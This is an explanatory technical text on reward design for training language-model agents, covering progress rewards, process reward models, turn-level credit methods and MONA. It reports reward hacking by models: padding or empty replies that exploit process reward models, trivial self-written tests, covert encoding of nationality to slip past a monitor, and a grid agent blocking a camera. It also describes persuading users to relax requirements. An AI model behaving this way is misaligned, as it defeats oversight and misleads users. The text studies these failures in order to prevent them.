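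Every task comes with a list of subgoals, hidden from the agent, that records which subgoals depend on which. A program counts a subgoal as met only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has met everything it depends on. Progress Φ is the share of subgoals met, with some partial credit for retrieving saved evidence. The reward for a step is

r = Φ(after) − Φ(before) − e / (number of subgoals),

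where e is 1 if the step contains an error and 0 otherwise. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the final progress minus the charges for errors. An agent that loses a piece of evidence and finds it again gains nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove that only differences in potential make every loop worth zero. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) = −F(0, x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is also a loop, so

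F(0, x) + F(x, y) − F(0, y) = 0.

If h(x) stands for F(0, x), this gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), a difference in potential. The proof applies to undiscounted rewards that depend only on the progress before and after a step.

A developer might instead reward the agent at every step for all the progress it has made so far. This cumulative reward can rank a failure above a success. Suppose the agent has ten steps and the final answer makes up a quarter of the progress. An agent that meets all the other subgoals on its first step and then stalls without answering receives 0.75 ten times, or 7.5. An agent that gains a tenth at every step and finishes with the right answer receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5.

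In general, if the answer's share of the progress is α and α is less than ½, such a pair exists whenever the number of steps T satisfies

T > 1 / (1 − 2α).

When α is ¼, three steps are enough. If all subgoals have equal weight, α is below ½ in any task with three or more subgoals.

Chen and colleagues compared the rewards by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images and text, in three ways. They applied the same penalty for errors in all three.

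| Reward for progress | Tasks completed, main test (500) | Subgoals met, main test | Tasks completed, new tasks (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% |
| Cumulative progress | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |

Rewarding changes beat the cumulative reward by 3.2 percentage points on the main test, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 5.6. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of test tasks but not in training, so repeating the training could give a different gap. The cumulative reward did slightly worse than no progress reward. On the main test, the agent without a progress reward met the most subgoals but completed fewer tasks than the agent rewarded for changes.

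The exact dependencies between subgoals mattered less. Replacing them with random ones lowered completion on the main test only from 25.8 to 24.6 percent. In a separate comparison with a larger model, rewarding progress instead of final-answer correctness raised completion from 53.5 to 60 percent.

Rewarding changes in progress also reduces the effect of errors in the progress measure. If the program overstates progress by 0.1 after each of 20 steps, adding up the progress scores makes the total reward 2 points too high, while adding up the changes makes it only 0.1 too high. When changes are rewarded, an error that disappears before the end doesn't affect the total, although it can still give credit or blame to the wrong step.

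Unlike shaping added to another reward, this method has no other reward to correct the progress measure. If nobody lists the arrival time among the subgoals, conversation A counts as complete and earns full reward. The agent then has no reason to look for an earlier flight.

### Adding up a model's scores

Chen and colleagues had programs that could check every subgoal. For written reasoning, developers often use a process reward model instead, and the simplest approach is to add up its scores.

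In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, using both step scores and correct answers as rewards. The model's solutions grew longer, and it ended up less accurate than a version rewarded only for correct answers.

When asked for the tenth term of a sequence of numbers, the trained model wrote a long series of tiny steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji. The process reward model scored the one-word step "nothing" at only 0.13, but every positive score adds to the total, which reached 146 for this solution.

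Gao and colleagues propose two fixes, both of which made training more stable. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps get no reward and poor ones get a penalty. The second, Delta, uses the difference between neighbouring scores. Most scores then cancel in the sum, as they do with differences in a potential, so adding steps no longer raises the total reward.

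Clip wouldn't help in the flight example. With a threshold of 0.8, A gets 0 and B gets −0.9. Since no further step can raise the total, Clip also gives the model a reason to stop early, as all-negative feedback does.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) observed the same problem in agents that learn by imitation in small grid worlds. In one world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. Rewards that could be positive or negative worked better in such worlds than rewards that were always negative. Gao and colleagues' separate reward for correct answers should reduce this risk, because a model that stops before answering doesn't receive that reward.

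### Crediting the weakest step

*Stop Summation* argues that summing the step scores is the main problem. In its experiments, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. Steps that planned a solution scored higher than steps that attempted the calculation and got it wrong. Summing widened the gap, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. After 80 updates, its average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

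Their alternative gives each step the lowest score from that step onward, up to and including the worst step in the solution. Later steps get zero. The idea comes from the way developers already choose between finished solutions, which is often to rank each solution by its weakest step. To apply it in training, the researchers multiply each score rᵢ by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T).

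The smaller the constant T, the closer the sum of the new scores is to the lowest rating. With their setting of T = 0.1, B's ratings of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 become roughly 0.11, 0.22 and 0.00, which add up to 0.33, close to the lowest rating of 0.3.

With this rule, the same model reached an average of 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached when rewarded only for correct answers. It needed only about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test. However, these averages come from the best version saved during training, so they make the method look better by leaving out its later breakdown.

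The minimum rule makes sense for a proof, where one wrong step usually spoils everything after it, but less sense for conversations and agent work, where a good step can repair an earlier one. In conversation B, the report on fares has the lowest rating, so the later booking gets no credit even though it gave the user what they wanted. Zhu and colleagues found that training on final results mainly made agents better at recovering from errors, a skill the minimum rule does not reward.

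### Progress as a better chance of success

Counting requirements gave the airport question no credit because it didn't meet one. The question did make a good booking more likely, though, and a reward can measure that directly. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress made by a step in a maths solution as

the chance of a correct answer after the step − the chance before it.

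Suppose the chance of booking the right flight starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the airport question, falls to 0.6 after the report on fares and reaches 1 with the booking. The three steps of conversation B then earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, a total of 0.5. In conversation A, the chance goes from 0.5 to 0, so the total is −0.5. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance, so padding can't increase it. The assistant also gets credit for the airport question when it asks it.

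The chance of success from a given point depends on which model finishes the task. Setlur and colleagues have a separate model, which they call the prover, complete the solution from each point. Using the policy's own chances would add nothing, because a standard training algorithm already computes the same advantages from the final results. Rewarding steps that raise the prover's chance of success can reinforce a useful step even when the rest of the policy's attempt fails.

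A prover that is too strong gives little information, because it can recover from almost any bad step. One that is too weak will fail even after a good step. Setlur and colleagues built provers of different strengths by letting a model make K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the best of K succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose a step raises p from 0.05 to 0.10. With one attempt, the measured progress is 0.05. With 4 attempts it is 0.16, and with 16 it is 0.25. With 128 attempts it drops to about 0.001, because the prover nearly always succeeds from either point.

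The reward must also be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance under a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing leaves a strong prover's chance high, so each rephrasing earned a high reward. The cumulative reward has the same flaw, because an agent earns more by holding on to its progress than by finishing.

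In the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained two of Google's small Gemma models on maths problems, adding the progress reward to a reward for the final outcome. Accuracy was more than 7 percent higher than with the outcome reward alone, and the models needed roughly a sixth as much training data to reach the outcome-only accuracy. The smaller Gemma model, before reinforcement learning, was the better prover for both. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore be useful, as long as it can distinguish the policy's good steps from its bad ones.

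These measurements require problems with known answers and many sampled completions from each point. To avoid sampling during every training run, Setlur and colleagues trained another model to predict progress. That brings back the risk that the policy will exploit the predictions.

### How policies exploit process reward models

Better rules for combining scores delay exploitation but don't prevent it. In the *Stop Summation* experiments with the minimum rule, the process rewards rose sharply at around update 270 while correct answers fell. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, and it gave these replies high scores. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

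Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, report an even larger gap. They trained policies on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students. The policies received process rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, but solved fewer than 4 percent of the problems. The researchers attribute 43 percent of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. They also found that process reward models often failed to detect corrupted logic, and they conclude that such models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning.

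*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that policies exploit these models by padding their responses or by using extremely few steps. A length penalty would discourage padding but reward empty replies.

A process reward model can be good at picking correct finished solutions and still be a bad training target. The one built for *Stop Summation* chose from 1,024 answers that another model had written to each problem. Its choice was correct 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a single random answer. The model that wrote the answers had not trained on the process reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces more of whatever scored well, so its solutions drift towards the kinds of text that the process reward model scores too highly.

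Training process reward models on examples of known exploits should help, but the policy can then find new ones. The researchers in these experiments noticed the problem because they could compare the rewards with correct answers. A developer training an assistant on open-ended conversations may have no correct answers to compare with, and so may see only that the reward is rising.

### Why progress is hard to define in conversation

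Chen and colleagues built their lists of subgoals from images that people had already annotated, and replayed a correct solution to each task to make sure it was possible. A conversation usually starts without such a list. In the London example, the user's first message mentions only the city and the day. If the developer scores the share of known requirements met, the assistant that immediately recommends a Friday flight to London gets a full score.

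The same measure can lower the score for asking a useful question. Suppose the assistant asks about arrival time and learns that the user has to land before 3 p.m. If the recommendation meets only two of the three requirements now known, measured progress falls from 1 to 2/3. The developer can avoid this by measuring progress against a full list of requirements from the start, but in practice that requires a simulated user with a fixed goal. Real users also change their minds, and a switch from Friday to Saturday could erase most of the measured progress even though the assistant did nothing wrong.

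Estimating the chance of success avoids the need for a list. The developer can continue the conversation many times with a simulated user, as Wu and colleagues did, and compare the results before and after a reply. But small samples give noisy estimates. Suppose the airport question really raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, and the developer samples ten continuations from each point. The standard error of the difference is

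√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.21,

which is about as large as the effect. With 400 continuations from each point the error falls to about 0.03, but this would take 800 simulated conversations to score one reply.

In a maths solution, only the model's own writing changes the situation from one step to the next, but in a conversation the user's replies change it too. If the assistant asks whether the user can leave from another airport and the user says no, the chance of success falls. A method that compares the chance of success before the question with the chance after the answer would penalise the assistant for asking. To avoid this, it would have to average over the answers that users might give.

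It would be much easier to ask users after every reply how close they feel to their goal. Rewarding the change in this rating would be better than adding up approvals, because extra pleasant turns would earn nothing unless the user felt closer to the goal at the end. But the total reward would then depend on what the user believes when the conversation ends. The user in conversation A believes everything is settled, so false reassurance would still earn the full reward.

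Some conversations have no goal to measure progress towards. Someone who wants to talk through a difficult decision may not know what a good result would be, and moving steadily towards a decision isn't always an improvement.

An unreliable estimate of progress is safer as a shaping term added to the reward than as the objective itself. If the developer uses the estimate as a potential and sets it to zero at the end of the conversation, a bad estimate may slow learning but won't change which policy is best. The developer still needs a sound reward for the whole conversation, because shaping won't correct that reward's mistakes.

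## Training on step and trajectory signals together

A check of the finished booking produces only one number, which doesn't show which turns mattered. Successes can also be very rare. If an assistant books the right flight in 2 percent of its attempts, about 85 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups.

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer a trivia question in the next. Before training, the model answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly. When they rewarded only correct answers, it ended up making no working searches and answering no questions correctly.

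In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. They built a process reward model that predicts the final score of an attempt as the sum of scores for its steps, then trained an agent on those predictions alone. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising.

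### Adding the two rewards

The obvious compromise is to reward both:

total reward = outcome + w × sum of ratings,

where the weight w says how much the ratings count. In the flight example, conversation A (wrong flight) gets 5.4w and conversation B (right flight) gets 1 + 1.6w. B wins only if w is below 1/3.8, or about 0.26.

That limit depends on how long the failed conversation is. If A continues to 20 turns, all rated 0.9, its ratings add up to 18 and the limit falls to 1/16.4. A weight that is safe at the start of training can therefore become unsafe as the assistant learns to have longer conversations. Using the mean rating avoids this, because A's mean is 0.9 at any length.

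| Ratings combined by | Failed conversation | B wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 turns | w < 0.26 |
| Sum | 20 turns | w < 0.06 |
| Mean | 6 or 20 turns | w < 2.7 |

A developer can't work out the limit for every pair of conversations in advance, but can plan for the worst case. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 on the mean ensures that every success scores higher than every failure. If the weight applies to the sum instead and conversations are capped at 20 turns, it has to be below 0.05.

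Even then, training can favour an assistant that fails more often, because training maximises the average reward over many conversations. Suppose w is 0.5 and applies to the mean rating. A blunt assistant books the right flight 80 percent of the time and has an average rating of 0.53, so its average reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.53, or about 1.07. A charming assistant succeeds only 65 percent of the time but has an average rating of 0.9, so its average reward is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.10. Training therefore favours the charming assistant, even though each of its failures scores below each of the blunt assistant's successes.

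With GRPO, putting a small weight w on the step ratings does not limit their influence in groups where every attempt fails. If two attempts fail with mean ratings of 0.9 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.9w and 0.7w, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1 whether w is 2 or 0.01. Early in training, most groups may be like this, and the assistant would mainly learn to earn higher ratings while still failing. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation solves this, since the advantages are then only ±0.1w.

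### Giving each turn its own credit

A single total also doesn't show which turn earned the reward. *MTDrive* (2026), which applies multi-turn training to autonomous driving, points out that a poor first turn gets rewarded if a good second turn makes the total positive. Its method, mtGRPO, gives each turn only its own reward and compares it with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts. This works if a turn's score already captures everything the turn is meant to achieve. In conversation, it would be myopic training again, because the airport question would get its 0.4 but no credit for the booking it made possible.

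Wei and colleagues keep the turns separate but let credit flow back from later ones. In a conversation of K turns, their method, MT-GRPO, gives turn k the advantage

Iₖ + αIₖ₊₁ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏO.

The term I measures how much better a turn's own reward is than those of other replies written at the same point, O is the advantage of the final result, and α discounts what comes later. The last turn gets only O. In the trivia task, the reward for the first turn depended on whether the search worked and what it returned.

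| Training reward | Search result score (out of 0.5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 5% |
| Answer only | 0 | 0% |
| Search and answer, merged into one score | 0.37 | 33% |
| Search and answer, credited by turn | 0.39 | 50% |

The last two versions rewarded the same things, so the gap between them comes from how they divided the credit. The searches were about equally good, and nearly all of the improvement was in the answers. With a merged score, a wrong answer that follows a good search gets part of the search's reward.

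The method is hard to use beyond two turns. It needs several replies at every turn, all written from exactly the same point, so a six-turn conversation with eight replies per turn requires 8⁵, or 32,768, attempts. All attempts must also have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues report that separate rewards for each turn also helped with PPO, which doesn't need these branching attempts.

Training with separate credit still requires choosing a weight. The airport question had an advantage of 0.2 measured by bookings and −0.4 measured by ratings. If ratings are given weight w, the combined advantage is 0.2 − 0.4w, so the assistant learns to ask only if w is below 0.5. An equally useful step that raters liked even less would need a lower weight.

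The names of these methods can be misleading. Multi-Turn GRPO, from He and colleagues, gives every response the same final reward. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes GTPO, which scores turns by fixed rules and credits each one with the discounted rewards that follow.

| Method | What a turn gets credit for |
|---|---|
| Multi-Turn GRPO | The final reward, shared equally by all turns |
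| mtGRPO | Its own reward |
| GTPO | Its own reward and later ones, discounted |
| MT-GRPO | Its own reward, later ones and the final result, each compared with other attempts |

### Getting step credit from the final result

Ratings are not the only source of step-level credit. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, extract it from the final results. Their method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of search results. It collects the actions that different attempts took there and compares the discounted returns that followed. The advantage of an action is

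A = A_episode + ω × A_step,

where A_episode compares whole attempts, as in GRPO, and A_step compares actions taken in the same situation. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1 and did not tune it.

One example comes from WebShop. In the first attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9 and without dividing by the standard deviation, the credit is as follows.

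| Action on the results page | Discounted return | A_step | A_episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.50 | +0.86 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −1.04 |

Basic GRPO would have given the first two actions the same credit. GiGPO still gives choosing the wrong item positive credit, because it came before a success, but less than choosing the right one. Both parts of GiGPO's formula are calculated from the result, so a rater's preferences can't make them conflict.

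Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating something and putting it away. Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own training runs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for GRPO and then GiGPO.

| Model and test | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 → 86.7 | 69.0 → 88.8 |
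| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 → 67.4 | 65.1 → 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 → 90.8 | 78.4 → 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 → 75.2 | 68.5 → 75.3 |

The gain in ALFWorld held up, but the smaller model's gain in WebShop mostly disappeared. WebShop results varied by six to eight points between runs, so neither figure is precise.

Performance dropped clearly when Feng and colleagues removed either part of the formula. Without A_episode, it fell on every kind of task, and without A_step, it fell most on the harder ones. The extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training round.

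GiGPO needs repeated situations. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of situations came up more than once, but conversations diverge after the first reply and rarely reach the same situation again. If nothing repeats, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) loosens the requirement by grouping similar situations. In a conversation, this could group two nearly identical transcripts when the user has mentioned the 3 p.m. limit in only one of them, which would make the comparison misleading.

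A learned predictor doesn't need repeats. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train one to estimate the final reward from any point in an attempt. Each turn's basic credit is the change in the estimate from the start of that turn to the start of the next, much like the change in the chance of success that Setlur and colleagues reward. The method therefore depends on the predictor's accuracy. In one search agent's training, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 percent of the variation in these estimates within an attempt, which supports using the turn as the unit of credit. Ren, Yang and colleagues report gains on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

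### Letting the result decide whether steps were good

*ATTNSR* (2026) takes its step credit from the policy's own attention, the internal weights that show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. The method traces these weights back from the final step to estimate how relevant each earlier step was. Attention can't show whether a step helped or hurt, so the result of the attempt decides that:

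reward for step k = 0.25 × C × (R − average R) × pₖ.

R is the result, "average R" is a running average over recent training, pₖ is the step's share of the attention, and C measures how clear the attention pattern is, from 0 to 1. The final step keeps the ordinary reward R.

Suppose recent attempts have succeeded 60 percent of the time and C is 1. In conversation B, the two turns before the booking share a bonus of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If the airport question has 70 percent of the attention, it gets 0.07. In conversation A, the first five replies share a penalty of 0.15. A's total is −0.15 and B's is 1.10. Adding turns can't raise A's total, because the shared amount doesn't grow with length.

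The method can still reward or penalize the wrong steps. A useful question gets a penalty if the conversation later fails, and a useless remark gets a bonus if the model happened to attend to it before a success. These errors should partly cancel over many attempts, as they do in GRPO.

With Qwen2.5-7B, success in ALFWorld rose from 91.2 percent (250 of 274 tasks) with ordinary PPO to 97.1 percent (266 tasks). A control that simply gave later steps larger shares reached 92.3 percent, but it also left out the confidence measure C, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of attention. Success on a set of simulated science tasks rose from 28.6 to 30.9 percent, which could be chance given the number of tests. There was no detectable gain on WebShop. The researchers suggest that the method helps less when tasks are short.

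These results all come from one training run per method. The statistical test for ALFWorld (p = 0.002) accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not in training. Another method, which has a language model judge each turn, reached 96.7 percent, one task fewer.

### Using the signals at different times

If adding the signals together is awkward, a developer can use them separately. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), an open recipe from the Chinese company Kuaishou for training a small agent, uses a different signal depending on the task. For most tasks, the agent gets 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. For tasks where the correct sequence of tool calls is known, the agent practises one call at a time and gets 1 only if the tool's name and every detail match the reference exactly. Exact matching would give 0 to any valid alternative, so it makes sense only for tasks with a single right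 sequence.

The recipe also uses a step rule as a condition for reward. An attempt earns its reward for completing the task only if all its output is in the correct format. The agent gets no reward for correct formatting alone.

The finished agent completed 41.5 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, up from 32.0 percent before reinforcement learning, and 56.7 percent of its retail tasks, up from 54.8 percent. These gains don't show that combining the two rewards helped, because *Klear-AgentForge* reports no version trained on only one of them and the final agent merges several separately trained models.

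Liu and colleagues alternate between the signals. Their method, RSPO, uses step scores to decide which attempts the agent sees, and final results to decide what it learns from them. Each cycle has three stages:

1. They train a copy of the agent on the step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts some tasks. They discard the step scores of these attempts and label each one with its actual result.
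3. They train the original agent for three updates on final results alone. Seven eighths of the data are its own attempts, and the rest are the copy's most successful ones.

Misleading step scores do less damage here because they never enter the reward for the final agent. If the copy learned to produce conversations like A, the booking check would score them 0, so they would not be selected and the exploration that produced them would be wasted.

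Averaged over both tests and both model sizes, RSPO raised the success rate by 4.9 percentage points with GRPO, 3.6 with GiGPO and 6.6 with PPO. The larger model gained less, and Liu and colleagues think this is because it already tries a wide range of approaches by itself. To find out where the benefit comes from, they varied the source of the borrowed attempts for the 1.5B model in WebShop.

| Source of the borrowed attempts | Success |
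|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 65.1% |
| The agent's own earlier attempts | 57.0% |
| A copy trained on final results | 64.1% |
| A copy trained on step scores | 70.6% |

Training a copy takes extra computation, which the comparison with plain GRPO doesn't account for. But the third version also trained a copy and gained nothing, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gains. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The choice of attempts mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues drew the copy's attempts at random instead of taking the best, success fell to 12.8 percent, apparently because most early attempts are failures.

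### A judge that has seen the answer

A rater who scores the airport question has to guess where it will lead. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this guesswork by showing the judge the solution. The agent works with a simulated user to write a Python function of up to 50 lines. The first message describes the function only roughly, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about the details. Ten hidden tests then check whether the function is correct.

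The judge is a language model that reads the conversation together with the reference code, which the agent never sees. Zhou and colleagues train it on pairs of complete conversations about the same task, one of which did better on the tests. It learns to give the turns of the better conversation a higher total by minimising, apart from a scaling constant,

−log σ(total for the better conversation − total for the worse one).

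This is the formula for ordinary preference training, except that it compares whole conversations and the judge has to divide the credit among turns. Next, the agent writes 16 possible replies at each turn, the judge ranks them, and preference training makes a reply from the top half more likely than one from the bottom half. As with CollabLLM, the agent is trained on one turn at a time, and the score accounts for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

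| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Functions that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring the better of two whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Step judge without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Step judge with the reference code | 40.4% |

The best version matched GPT-4o, a much larger model. Without the reference code, the step judge did worse than plain comparison of whole conversations (fourth row). Splitting credit among turns helped only when the judge had information that the agent lacked.

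Even with the same reference code, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B was a much weaker judge, and the length and format of a reply easily skewed its judgments. The scoring rule also had to average over the words in a reply. When Zhou and colleagues removed the averaging, the agent wrote shorter and shorter replies and its success rate fell to 3.6 percent.

The trained judge needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations, the method did worse than comparing whole conversations, and it did better only with more data. The judge also needs a task with a reference solution. In the flight example, a developer could give it the user's full list of requirements and the flights available from each airport. A developer has nothing comparable to give the judge when a user wants help with a difficult decision.

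### The case against credit from later results

All of these methods assume that the final result is the better signal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that training on later results is dangerous when the final measure has flaws, because the agent can learn a plan that exploits them. They distinguish an exploit within one step from a *multi-step* exploit, which requires at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone.

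If the booking check uses the requirements the user holds at the end, an assistant could persuade the user that arrival times don't matter much and then book the late flight. The persuasion gets no reward by itself, but the booking would fail the check without it. Training on the final check rewards both steps.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, and the agent gets no credit for anything that happens afterwards. In symbols, it picks the action that maximises

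immediate reward + approval,

with a discount factor of 0. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like but must not use the actual consequences. An agent trained this way has no reason to prepare an exploit for a later step, even one that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards.

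In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

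In the second, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning it and conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy dropped sharply. The MONA version's accuracy didn't change, and was about the best possible without using nationality.

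The third was a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task once it sees the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result became the summary's score. The hidden use of nationality came back because the summary-writer learned to influence the frozen copy. Wu and colleagues score replies in the same way when they sample the rest of a conversation. If the measure at the end is flawed, such a score can teach the assistant to exploit the flaw even though the training is short-sighted.

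Farquhar and colleagues rank forms of approval by how much they depend on what actually happens. The safest is to ask whether the overseer could finish the task from that point, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful a step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Giving the prediction to a cleverer forecaster is riskier, because traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

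The researchers designed every experimental setting to contain an exploit, and both language-model settings have only two steps. In the programming task, they told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results therefore show that MONA removes an incentive where one exists, but not how often ordinary training finds such exploits.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be unlikely to discover Move 37, the AlphaGo move that Go experts first took for a mistake. The language-model experiments hardly measure this loss, because the reward lost there came from cheating. The grid world gives a better idea of it. When the researchers added heavy noise to the approval, the agent that looked only one step ahead completed the task less consistently. Planning a few steps ahead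 restored good performance without leading the agent to block the camera, so a limited horizon may be a reasonable compromise.

MONA also doesn't help with exploits that fit into one step, such as flattery or a false confirmation. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA mainly for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

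### When the signals disagree

Conversation A has the better ratings, but conversation B has the right flight, so any method that uses both signals needs a rule for when they conflict.

One rule is to *rank by outcome and use step ratings to break ties*. Every success ranks above every failure, and the ratings matter only between two successes, such as when choosing the politer of two correct bookings. Between two failures, the share of requirements met is a better tiebreaker than approval, which would teach the assistant to be pleasant while failing. This rule suits tasks with a check that is hard to game and that the agent passes at least occasionally, such as repairing software with a good set of hidden tests. If the agent almost never succeeds, step scores can still help it explore, as in RSPO.

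Ranking by outcome is a poor rule when the check is weak. Wei and colleagues' trivia task had exact answers to check against, but the coding model in the MONA experiments wrote part of its own check, so ranking by outcome would have put its trivial tests first.

Another rule treats *steps as limits on permitted actions*. The outcome counts only if no step broke a rule:

reward = outcome if every step was permitted, 0 otherwise.

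This suits agents that can do lasting damage, such as those that make payments or delete files. A correct booking shouldn't excuse paying without the user's consent, but under a weighted sum it could. The limits should be definite rules, such as "no payment before the user confirms", rather than minimum ratings. A minimum rating of 0.5 for every reply would reject conversation B for its airport question and accept every reply in conversation A.

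Penalties in training work only on detected violations, and the loan model learned to use nationality in a way that its monitor missed. Blocking an action is safer because the agent then can't take it, whatever it has learned. But Farquhar and colleagues note that this works only where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few other ways to reach the same end. For example, blocking a payment in a booking system is much easier than blocking every way of pressuring a user.

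The remaining option is to let *far-sighted approval decide alone*, as in MONA. It suits tasks where the agent can influence how its final result is measured and an expert can judge whether each step makes sense on its own, such as when an agent writes the tests for its own code or edits the logs that its supervisors read. It suits the flight example badly if the approver is the rater described at the beginning, who sees only the next reply and prefers A throughout. It also leaves a good check unused where one exists. Zhu and colleagues found that scoring steps directly worked well when the scores were exact, but few overseers can score nearly that accurately in open-ended work.

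A developer can use different rules for different parts of a conversation. For the flight assistant, the developer could use the booking check to choose between attempts and have the software block any payment that the user hasn't confirmed. Turns where the assistant suggests dropping a requirement need different treatment, because they change what the check will measure. An overseer could judge those turns by whether the suggestion was honest and useful to the user, and the assistant would get no credit for the easier booking that followed.
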